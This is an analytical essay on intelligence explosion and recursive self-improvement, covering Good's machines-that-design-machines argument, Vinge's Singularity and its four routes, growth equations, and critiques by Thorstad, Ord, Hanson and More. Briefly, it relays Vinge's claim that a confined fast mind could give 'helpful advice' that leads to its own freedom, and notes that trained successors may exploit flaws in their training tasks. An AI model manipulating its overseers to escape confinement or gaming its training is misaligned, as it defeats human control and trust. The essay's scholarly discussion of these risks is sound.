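# Intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement without a specified mechanism

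## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it means to leave the route open

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid growth in intelligence in which intelligent systems produce more intelligent ones, which are better still at producing the next. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design better machines. The machine learning theory pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later gave their own versions. Each account is abstract in that it gives a reason why intelligence would keep rising but leaves the technical route open, so it doesn't depend on one particular way of making a system more intelligent.

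Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements raise its ability to make further improvements. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) uses "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and "our models must be discarded". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the end state. This causal order is helpful because each step can fail to lead to the next. For example, a system might keep improving its own ability to improve, but by a little less each time, and never cause an intelligence explosion.

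In practice, writers use these terms less consistently. The economist Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected quotations from Good onwards in which "singularity" alone has several meanings. The economist Robin Hanson used it for an overwhelming departure from past trends, with a world economy that doubles every week to month instead of every fifteen years or so. For William Nordhaus, another economist, it is the time when economic growth crosses 20 percent a year. In mathematics, it is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses a version with three parts, which are a quantity (here the general intelligence of artificial agents), accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. The third part is an extra claim, because an explosion that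 began at a low level and soon stopped would not amount to a break in history.

### How fast is explosive?

"Rapid" leaves room for disagreement, and people have used all of it. The survey paper *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets the bar at exponential growth in AI capabilities, although its wording, in which AI develops better AI "faster and better than the last time", really describes something steeper. At the other extreme, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. One equation shows how far apart these two definitions are:

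dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is the level of intelligence, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p expresses how strongly the present level raises the speed of growth. Dividing both sides by I gives the proportional growth rate, kI^(p−1), and the behaviour of the process depends on whether p − 1 is negative, zero or positive.

If p is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as intelligence rises, so intelligence still increases, but more slowly than any exponential. If p equals 1, the proportional growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, every gain raises the proportional growth rate, and the result is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. From a starting level of 1, that date is 1/(k(p − 1)).

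If k = 0.1 per year and I = 1 at the start, growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever the exponent p. The solution is I = (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, I = e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for p = 1.5.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

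The three columns hardly differ for the first five years, then diverge because their doubling times differ. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. These times keep shrinking and add up to exactly 20 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 20.

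In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date at which the model reaches infinity marks a time before which something outside the model has to take over. That date is also hard to predict from early growth. With p = 1.1 it moves out to year 100, and at year 19 intelligence stands at 8.2, not far from the 6.7 of a plain exponential. Real measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, as Ord points out, and would do little to distinguish the two curves when p is close to 1.

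"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute units, since each year adds more than the last, but its percentage rate stays constant. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Because exponential growth can be this slow, most writers on explosions have had something faster in mind, usually hyperbolic growth.

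The equation leaves out an intermediate case. If growth is proportional to I multiplied by the logarithm of I, the percentage growth rate rises for ever, but intelligence is finite at every date. Ord shows that it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Cunningham notes that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already named the two kinds of explosion: in "Type I", growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any moment, and in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. Only Type II meets the strict definition of Cunningham and colleagues, though Type I would surely also deserve the word "explosion" for anyone living through it.

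### Fast progress, human-level machines and automated research

Very fast progress is possible without an intelligence explosion. Ord imagines AI making research ten times faster, with nothing to make that speed-up grow. The world would get a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous, but progress would follow the same curve as before in a tenth of the time.

An intelligence explosion is also different from a machine reaching human level, because the term describes how capability grows rather than how much of it a machine has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the onset of self-amplifying growth at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability yields enough extra research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. This point isn't tied to a fixed level of intelligence, so systems well short of people in most respects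 might reach it if they were good enough at AI research, while systems equal to people in every respect might not.

Full automation of AI research is the condition people most often mistake for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the related ideas in a table of definitions. A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, which is true of most technologies. *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. People might still do the research jobs because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems alone can speed up progress in AI capabilities, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, means growth to infinity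 in finite time.

Fully automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. If p = 0.5, a laboratory with no human researchers would keep improving its systems indefinitely, but its growth rate would fall every year. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues criticize this claim because an explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find. Progress could also accelerate before research is fully automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes a possible future in which efficiency gains compound while people still choose the research directions and judge the results.

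### Competing senses of recursive self-improvement

The term for the mechanism, "recursive self-improvement", is even less settled than the term for the process. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, observes that everyone takes it to involve feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but that people agree on nothing beyond that. Some count any such feedback. The loosest sense covers every technology that contributes to its own improvement, including machine tools that cut the parts for better machine tools. It also covers most of AI's history, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether anything new is under way.

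Others reserve the term for full autonomy. Anthropic's essay defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human involvement, and adds that this has not yet happened. But Clark also used the term more broadly in a newsletter of the same month, quoted by Cunningham, which described both a "maximalist" version, the autonomous design of a successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and compounds. A third usage depends on the strength of the feedback and counts only faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the term for technical purposes and ask instead whether there is self-sustaining acceleration. That seems right when the question is about speed, because a definition based on autonomy would include an autonomous laboratory whose progress is slowing to a halt and exclude a half-automated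 one whose progress is accelerating.

Writers also disagree about what "self" means. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that understands its own workings and edits them directly, for example one that notices its working memory is too small for research and enlarges it. This definition excludes an AI researcher that trains a successor whose workings it cannot inspect. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* draws a similar line between "hard" self-modification, in which memories and goals carry over intact, and an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones. By contrast, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good's idea as feedback within technological development as a whole, which can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing infrastructure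 together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats the "self" as purely structural.

The wide reading fits the abstract accounts better, because Good's reasoning doesn't require the designer and the machine it designs to be the same. Lermen's distinction still matters for how an improvement loop would behave. Direct self-editing would give fast feedback. Designers who can't see how a system works internally may know what is wrong with it but not how to fix it, and they may train successors that learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks.

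### The routes an account leaves open

Vinge named four ways to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Within AI alone, Ord lists loops in which AI develops new tools for making chips, designs better chips for existing factories, makes the main training run of the next model cheaper or more effective, adjusts its own weights (the numbers that training sets), or rewrites the software around the model. *From AGI to ASI* adds two mechanisms that involve no better design, one through data and the other through the division of labour among many specialised agents.

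An abstract account does not assume any particular one of these routes, so it is hard to refute. If someone proved that one route was closed, for example that a certain kind of neural network could improve no further, the others would remain open. But without a specified route, we cannot estimate k or p, or know how long one pass around the loop takes. Ord's examples of the time per pass range from seconds, for software that directs an existing model, through months, for better training methods, to decades, for a successor to the ultraviolet light process that prints the most advanced chips. Any conclusion about speed therefore has to rest on something outside the abstract argument.

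### What every account must still assume

An intelligence explosion has to meet four conditions, whatever it is that raises intelligence. The first is a loop, which requires more than a series of improvements. A system that doubles its accuracy at reading X-rays has become more capable but is no better at AI research. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, Yudkowsky counted self-improvement as recursive only if it increases the capacity to improve, and not just performance on some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that AI doing a growing share of research work does not by itself demonstrate such a loop, and that a better component need not make the whole system a better researcher.

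Each pass must also yield large enough returns. In the equation, p must be at least 1 for percentage growth to hold steady and above 1 for it to rise. This requirement applies to the whole process, so strong early returns are not enough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, notes that even proven gains in a system's ability to make improvements over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord makes the corresponding mathematical point that whether a process reaches infinity depends on its returns at every level. Stronger returns later can offset weak returns over one stretch, so a measurement over a limited range is evidence but not proof.

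The cycle also has to be short enough. If every cycle doubles intelligence, a cycle of one month multiplies it by 4,096 in a year, while a cycle of ten years gives growth of about 7 percent a year. The equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous, whereas real systems improve in cycles. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time. He proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, no gain per cycle, however large, leads to infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many cycles fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Reaching infinity by a finite date requires cycles that shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite time. Cycles of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year, but the total for cycles of one year, then a half, a third and a quarter, and so on, grows without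 limit. If the cycles do shorten fast enough, adding the same fixed amount in each is enough to reach infinity.

The hyperbola in the table is therefore a poor guide to the last stage of any real explosion. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would be faster than exponential while AI takes over the research and generation times shrink, then become a very steep exponential once they can shrink no further, and finally level off.

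The remaining assumption, room to grow, concerns that height. Thorstad stresses how much room the classic accounts need, since their proponents commonly envisage machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Fast growth often ends long before it reaches that scale. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times roughly following a hyperbola, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite by 2026. The projections Thorstad cites have it flattening out at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord, who also expects a plateau, replies in effect that a plateau is no objection if it is high enough, because a hyperbola that fits for only a few years may still fit over a very large range of capability. They disagree about how far the ceiling is above the starting point, and anyone who leaves the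 route open has to argue for that distance on other grounds.

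## Good's argument from machines that design machines

The argument takes up two sentences near the start of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that is mostly about how the brain stores and recalls meaning. Written out as numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
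2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

### What follows from the definition

Good defines his first machine as one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Machine design is such an activity, so the machine would far surpass everyone at that too. Thorstad objects to Chalmers that intelligence and design ability are different things. Many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. This objection doesn't apply to Good's first machine, which is by definition better than people at both. But the definition doesn't cover its successors, and a successor that was better only at other things would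 end the chain of machines designing better machines.

Good's claim that human intelligence would be left far behind also follows from his definition, without an explosion, because the first machine would already be far ahead of us. His best-known remark doesn't depend on an explosion either. He said this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, and a single machine that never improved could take over the inventing. Someone who rejects the explosion can therefore still accept most of what makes the passage alarming.

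The claim that the machine could design something better than itself requires the further assumption that the quality of a design depends mainly on the skill of the designer. If it does, a machine that is a better designer than the people who built it can improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The argument is weaker if the builders reached their design through long trial and error, as Good expected they would, because a more skilful designer might still have to run the trials. It fails if the first design is already close to the best possible one.

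Somebody also has to build what the machine designs. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. That answers the objection about the machine's motives, but making equipment takes money and factories and is not a purely intellectual activity.

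### From better machines to an explosion

The biggest gap in the argument is between "could design even better machines" and "explosion". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50 percent more capable, that successor designs one that is 25 percent more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good's third step requires, but none reaches 2.4 times the capability of the first.

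Even if the gains don't shrink, each redesign may be harder than the last. Suppose every machine is 50 percent better at design than the one before it, and the first redesign takes a year. A machine with 1.5 times the ability finishes the same job in two-thirds of the time. After ten redesigns, the latest machine is about 58 times as able as the first, but the time this takes depends on how much harder the redesigns get.

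| Difficulty of each redesign | Time for the second redesign | Time for all ten | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 8 months | 2.9 years | Hyperbolic |
| 1.5 times the last | 12 months | 10 years | Exponential |
| Twice the last | 16 months | 50 years | Slower than exponential |

Good's first three steps are true in every row. His "unquestionably" amounts to assuming the top row, or something close to it.

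Good came closest to defending that assumption in a remark about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had described a longer progression, in which going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the cost many times, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage.

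Good's argument would have its missing premise, that difficulty rises slowly, if doubling the budget kept producing leaps of that size. But he offered the ratio as a guess about the range from ordinary human ability to just beyond the best, and gave no reason to expect it to hold above that. Later writers focused on this gap. Yudkowsky restates Good's thesis as a series of steps in which each machine builds a smarter one, and identifies the returns on reinvested cognitive work as the key issue. Chalmers repairs the argument by adding the premise that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

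### One machine against a research community

Good compares his machine with "any man", which means one person at a time. But many people contribute to building an advanced machine. A machine that outdid every individual mathematician, programmer and chip designer might still make slower progress than the thousands of them who together built it.

The AI researcher François Chollet takes this point much further in an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In the summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet holds that human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilization, and that this larger system has been improving itself for a long time. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a single mind, and "techne", a wider problem-solving ability that can draw on tools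 and other technology. Good's definition covers only intelligence, but the progress he wants to explain probably owes more to techne.

The machine wouldn't have to rebuild civilization by itself, because it could read the same literature and use the same instruments as its builders. It would in effect join the research community, and its impact would depend on how much it added. Individual capacity also matters a good deal. Chollet complains that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers that this describes a human fairly well from a chimpanzee's perspective.

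Copying machines and running them faster could add a very large amount of design work. Suppose one machine does the design work of ten good researchers and the field has 10,000 of them. A thousand copies would match the field, and so would a hundred copies running ten times as fast, provided the work divides as well among copies as it does among people. Good thought it might divide better among machines. In 1962 he pointed out that linked machines could act as one, whereas human committees have to rely on "the slow medium of speech". In a note, he also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, though he found other explanations for the limits of human brains more acceptable.

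Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons, but this does not mean that a machine built from them would think a million times as fast as a person. He also stressed that far more of the brain works at once than in any computer of the time, and concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well.

Copies also need hardware. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the computing power that runs AI researchers from the computing power that runs experiments, and a shortage of either could hold back progress. A thousand copies sharing one laboratory's experimental hardware would spend much of their time waiting for results. Copying and speed can therefore close the gap in labour, but they don't by themselves provide the other things a research community uses.

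In one respect, Good set the threshold higher than he needed to. His machine must surpass people at everything, including poetry and politics, but only its design ability matters to the argument. *When Machines Improve Machines*, by Vinding, quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who start from an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". Good's argument could start from this narrower ability, although the AI should be compared with the whole field and not with its best member.

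### The brain theory and the forecast

Much of the 1965 paper sets out a theory of the brain that the argument does not depend on. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a single element of thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that are active together for a fraction of a second. Good added smaller "subassemblies", which stay active for typically about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and influence which assembly comes next. In his theory, people associate two ideas largely because the ideas' assemblies share subassemblies.

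Good hoped that the subassembly theory would help people design the first ultraintelligent machine, which he expected to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. None of the four steps in his argument mentions any of this, so refuting the theory would not weaken the argument. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He had made the same argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which was based on a lecture at IBM about an early kind of neural network. There he supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur once people used it to design a better one.

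His forecasts did assume a particular route to the machine, since he based them partly on the number of neurons in the brain and the likely speed and price of electronic parts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) he still expected one within a few decades. As of 2026, no machine meets his definition. His guess about the design has proved more accurate than his dates, because today's most capable systems are very large neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware.

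Good's argument is about what would happen after the machine arrived, so a missed date doesn't refute it. In 1959 he also claimed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". The record counts against that claim, because AI systems have been useful for many years while falling well short of ultraintelligence. Good inferred from it that there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted people to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give humanity a chance to adapt.

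### Diminishing returns and the reply open to Good

Cunningham and colleagues object that returns may diminish, as in the bottom row of the table, and cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They add that Good's inference can also fail if there is a bottleneck. If half the time a redesign takes is spent on experiments that no designer can speed up, even an infinitely able designer can only halve the total time.

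An editor of the volume containing Good's 1962 essay raised a version of this objection in a bracketed paragraph directly below the essay. The editor warned that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them.

Good's best reply rests on his definition of "explosive", which a note to the 1962 essay gives as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is much weaker than the sense Cunningham and colleagues use, growth to infinity in finite time, and it doesn't require the growth rate to keep rising. Machines that did a century of research in a decade and then slowed down would qualify. Such a burst is possible despite diminishing returns if the machines add enough research effort at the start. Many fields have kept advancing as their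 problems got harder by adding researchers, and copying a machine is far quicker than training a person. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a similar fallback position, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but it is credible that self-improvement could bring changes relevant to safety in a short time.

This reply is a good one, but to use it Good would have to give up the word "unquestionably". The size and length of the burst depend on quantities that he never estimated. The weaker sense also covers a one-off jump in the speed of research without feedback. MIRI cites the "impressively fast" gains that Go-playing programs had recently made as an example of rapid progress without self-improvement.

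### What Good's account needs

For an explosion that feeds itself, Good's account needs all of the following:

- **A first machine that someone pays for.** Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, whose value to the world one estimate put at £100 billion or more. He doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million to build it.
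- **Enough added research.** The machine and its copies must contribute enough to change the pace of the whole field, which is a different test from beating any one person.
- **Successors that are better at design.** Gains in other abilities do not continue the chain.
- **Difficulty that rises more slowly than design ability.** If the two rise equally fast, growth is only exponential.
- **Building and testing that keep up with design.** Otherwise better designs wait for factories, computing power or experimental results.
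- **Room above the first machine.** In 1962 Good allowed that machines might never match gifted people, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An explosion also needs the next ceiling to be far above that level, and he gave no argument for this.

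## Vinge's Singularity and its four routes

Vinge's argument can begin in more ways than Good's, which depends on someone building an ultraintelligent machine. In his essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge argues that technology is about to create "entities with greater than human intelligence" and that the change will be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He quotes Good's passage and thinks it captures the essence of the runaway, but the entities in his own version could be computers, networks or people.

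### Why four routes are better than one

Vinge's four routes are computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He observed that people arguing about computers mostly disagreed over whether a machine could equal a human being. If it could, he had little doubt that someone would build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He thought a network might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.

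Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. He still thought so seventeen years later, when he called the breadth of the research one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity is likely (Vinge, 2010, *The Technological Singularity*). He added that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers contribute to it, many unknowingly.

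How much having four routes raises the chance of success depends on whether they can fail independently. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 76 percent. Now suppose that all four need computer hardware to keep improving, that there is a 60 percent chance it will, and that each route then has an independent 50 percent chance of working. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 56 percent, and adding more routes that depend on the same hardware improvements could not raise it above 60 percent.

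Vinge wrote in 1993 that three of his four routes, computers, networks and interfaces, depend largely on better hardware. In notes from 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth, biology, depends on it indirectly. He later changed the list. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005) treats biological improvement as one way of amplifying human intelligence, and the 2010 list has no separate entry for it. The new fourth entry is "Digital Gaia", a very dense network of sensors, controls and processors inside ourselves and everything we make.

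More routes make it more likely that something will surpass human intelligence, but they don't make it more likely that an explosion will follow. A child with a biologically improved brain would need about twenty years to grow up and become a researcher, so each round of improvement would be slow. A network that woke up might be superhuman at many things but not especially good at designing better networks.

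### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in people. Someone improving a person can start with a working mind instead of first having to work out what a mind is in order to build one from nothing. One of the precedents he cites, which he admits are conjectural, is the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals.

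Many of the projects Vinge proposed were modest, such as entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments and building decision software that took guidance from its user as well as giving it. He thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might reach the Singularity before anything else. Connecting computers directly to the brain looked harder. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require placing a huge number of electrodes very precisely, and adding it without displacing normal vision would be even harder.

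Vinge's argument is a good reason to expect people with computers to pass some threshold early. He thought they already had, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. But such teams didn't start a runaway, so outscoring individual people can't be enough to start one.

The advantage of starting with a working brain may also be temporary. Nobody can copy a brain or run it faster, and it is hard to modify, so amplification could be the easiest way to begin but a poor way to continue. Vinge came close to this view in 2010, when he noted that the human side of a network of people and machines is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

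He had also hoped that this path would be clearly safer, but he couldn't conclude that it was, because people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness and a creature designed from scratch might be more benign.

### The argument for speed

Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, Vinge expects progress to be much faster and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supports this with an analogy from evolution:

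1. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Selection tests a variation by letting the animal live or die, so the world serves as its own simulator.
2. People can run the test in their heads. Someone can work out that a branch won't bear their weight without climbing onto it. This lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.
3. Machines could run such simulations much faster than brains do. The resulting world would differ from our past as radically as we differ from the lower animals.

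Vinge calls the result an "exponential runaway", but if each generation takes less time to arrive than the last, growth is faster than exponential unless each also brings a smaller gain. In 1998 he told several critics that he did not mean that anything becomes infinite.

The analogy is good evidence that a new way of testing ideas can speed up adaptation by orders of magnitude. However, it rests on one past case, which had no self-improvement loop. For nearly all of human history, people's ability to simulate the world did not lead them to build better simulators, and they accumulated knowledge with brains that stayed much the same. The precedent therefore shows only one jump, not the series of increasingly frequent jumps that Vinge's argument requires.

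Simulation also replaces real tests only where its model is accurate. If nobody knows how a drug affects the liver, thinking about it a thousand times faster won't reveal the side effects. Many of the what-ifs people run in their heads are reliable because someone once learned the answer through slower, real-world testing.

Hanson pressed Vinge on this argument in a discussion he organised. He invited 34 people to comment (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, but Good, who was also invited, did not. Vinge replied, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

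In *Singularity*, a message to that list, Hanson (1998) interpreted the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and raised two problems. Progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became enormously faster, but the rate of progress did not increase much, at least as economists usually measure it.

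Hal Finney, a participant on the list, replied that computers still supplied only a tiny share of the world's thinking, and that their effect might become visible once they supplied most of it. Hanson answered that even if total computing power were what mattered and kept growing at its present rate, growth might reach a doubling every two years or so. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

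Hanson's evidence counts strongly against any simple link between processor speed and growth. It can't rule out Finney's threshold, which concerns a range that nobody had observed by 1998. But Vinge's analogy doesn't show where the threshold is, or how steeply progress would rise beyond it.

Vinge was unsure how long the transition would take. His 2003 notes distinguish a "hard takeoff", in which the shift to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In a later essay, which Gizmodo excerpted, he based the possibility of a hard takeoff on the rise of humans among the animals and on fast malicious code such as the Slammer worm. The worm is weak evidence because the speed at which finished software copies itself onto existing computers is a poor guide to how quickly anyone can discover better software.

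### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways in which a mind could surpass ours. One is "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs faster. He uses it to argue that nobody could safely confine such a mind. His example is a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

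By "strong superhumanity", Vinge means more than a mind that runs faster. He finds it hard to say exactly what it would be like, so he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He allows that the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

This example weakens his own argument about speed. Machines that only run simulations faster would produce weak superhumanity. Somebody would still have to work out the rewiring to reach strong superhumanity, and the evolutionary analogy gives no reason to think this would be quick.

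A fast human mind would have a better chance than a fast dog, because people can study how minds work, write down what they find and build on it over a thousand years of thought. The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen commentators, accepted that weak superhumanity would probably come easily after human-level AI, but he doubted that strong superhumanity would follow quickly. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not made anyone much smarter. A community of people can also divide up its thinking, which gives it some of the advantages of a single fast mind. And a fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

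Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. If researchers could model the intelligence of a small insect, a million times more memory and speed would let them model many very fast insects, but anything better would require improved design methods.

Vinge replied to More about the speed of the transition by referring him back to the evolutionary analogy. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. This reply doesn't answer More's objection, because the analogy is about how fast a mind tests ideas, and More was asking where the better ideas would come from.

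More also thought that even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually, because a superintelligence would need money, equipment and the cooperation of slower organisations. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford agreed that there would always be some resistance to change, and expected those whose intelligence took off to remain physically dependent on everyone else. Vinge replied that such beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure. That may be right in the long run, but they would have to use our factories to build the first of it, and could go only as fast as those factories allowed.

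### The runaway, the horizon and inevitability

Vinge's "Singularity" combines the claims that intelligence will grow in a runaway process, that events beyond that point can't be predicted, and that competition makes this inevitable. Each claim could be true without the others. If superhuman intelligence developed over two centuries, the result might be impossible to predict even without a runaway. A runaway might be predictable in outline. And either a runaway or an unpredictable outcome might be possible but never happen, because people decided against it.

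By 1998, the runaway had become the least central of the three. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and that progress afterward would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Neither claim is about speed. When Bostrom asked whether a near-vertical rise was part of the definition, Vinge called it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, so an intelligence explosion would probably accompany his Singularity but does not define it.

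Vinge also distinguished his idea from an older one. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge quotes the remark, which survives only in Ulam's paraphrase, and says von Neumann still appears to have been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected more technical riches than people could properly absorb.

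Accelerating human invention would support the remark that Ulam reported, but it would not be enough for Vinge's Singularity, which requires a new kind of mind.

#### The prediction horizon

The claim about prediction came from Vinge's work as a novelist. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully met "an opaque wall across the future", because any realistic story soon had to include characters more intelligent than its author. Vinge chose the word "singularity" by analogy with physics and mathematics, for a place where a simple model stops working and a more complicated description must replace it.

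More of the commentators attacked this claim than any other. Vinge had compared our understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't reason abstractly at all. People can, so we should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable mind, even if slowly. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed that we already know some limits on any future intelligence. It very probably could not send signals faster than light, and mathematicians have proved that some computing problems can't be solved efficiently by any ordinary or quantum computer. Bostrom objected that if we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, we would have no reason to try to steer it, since we could not foresee the effects of our actions.

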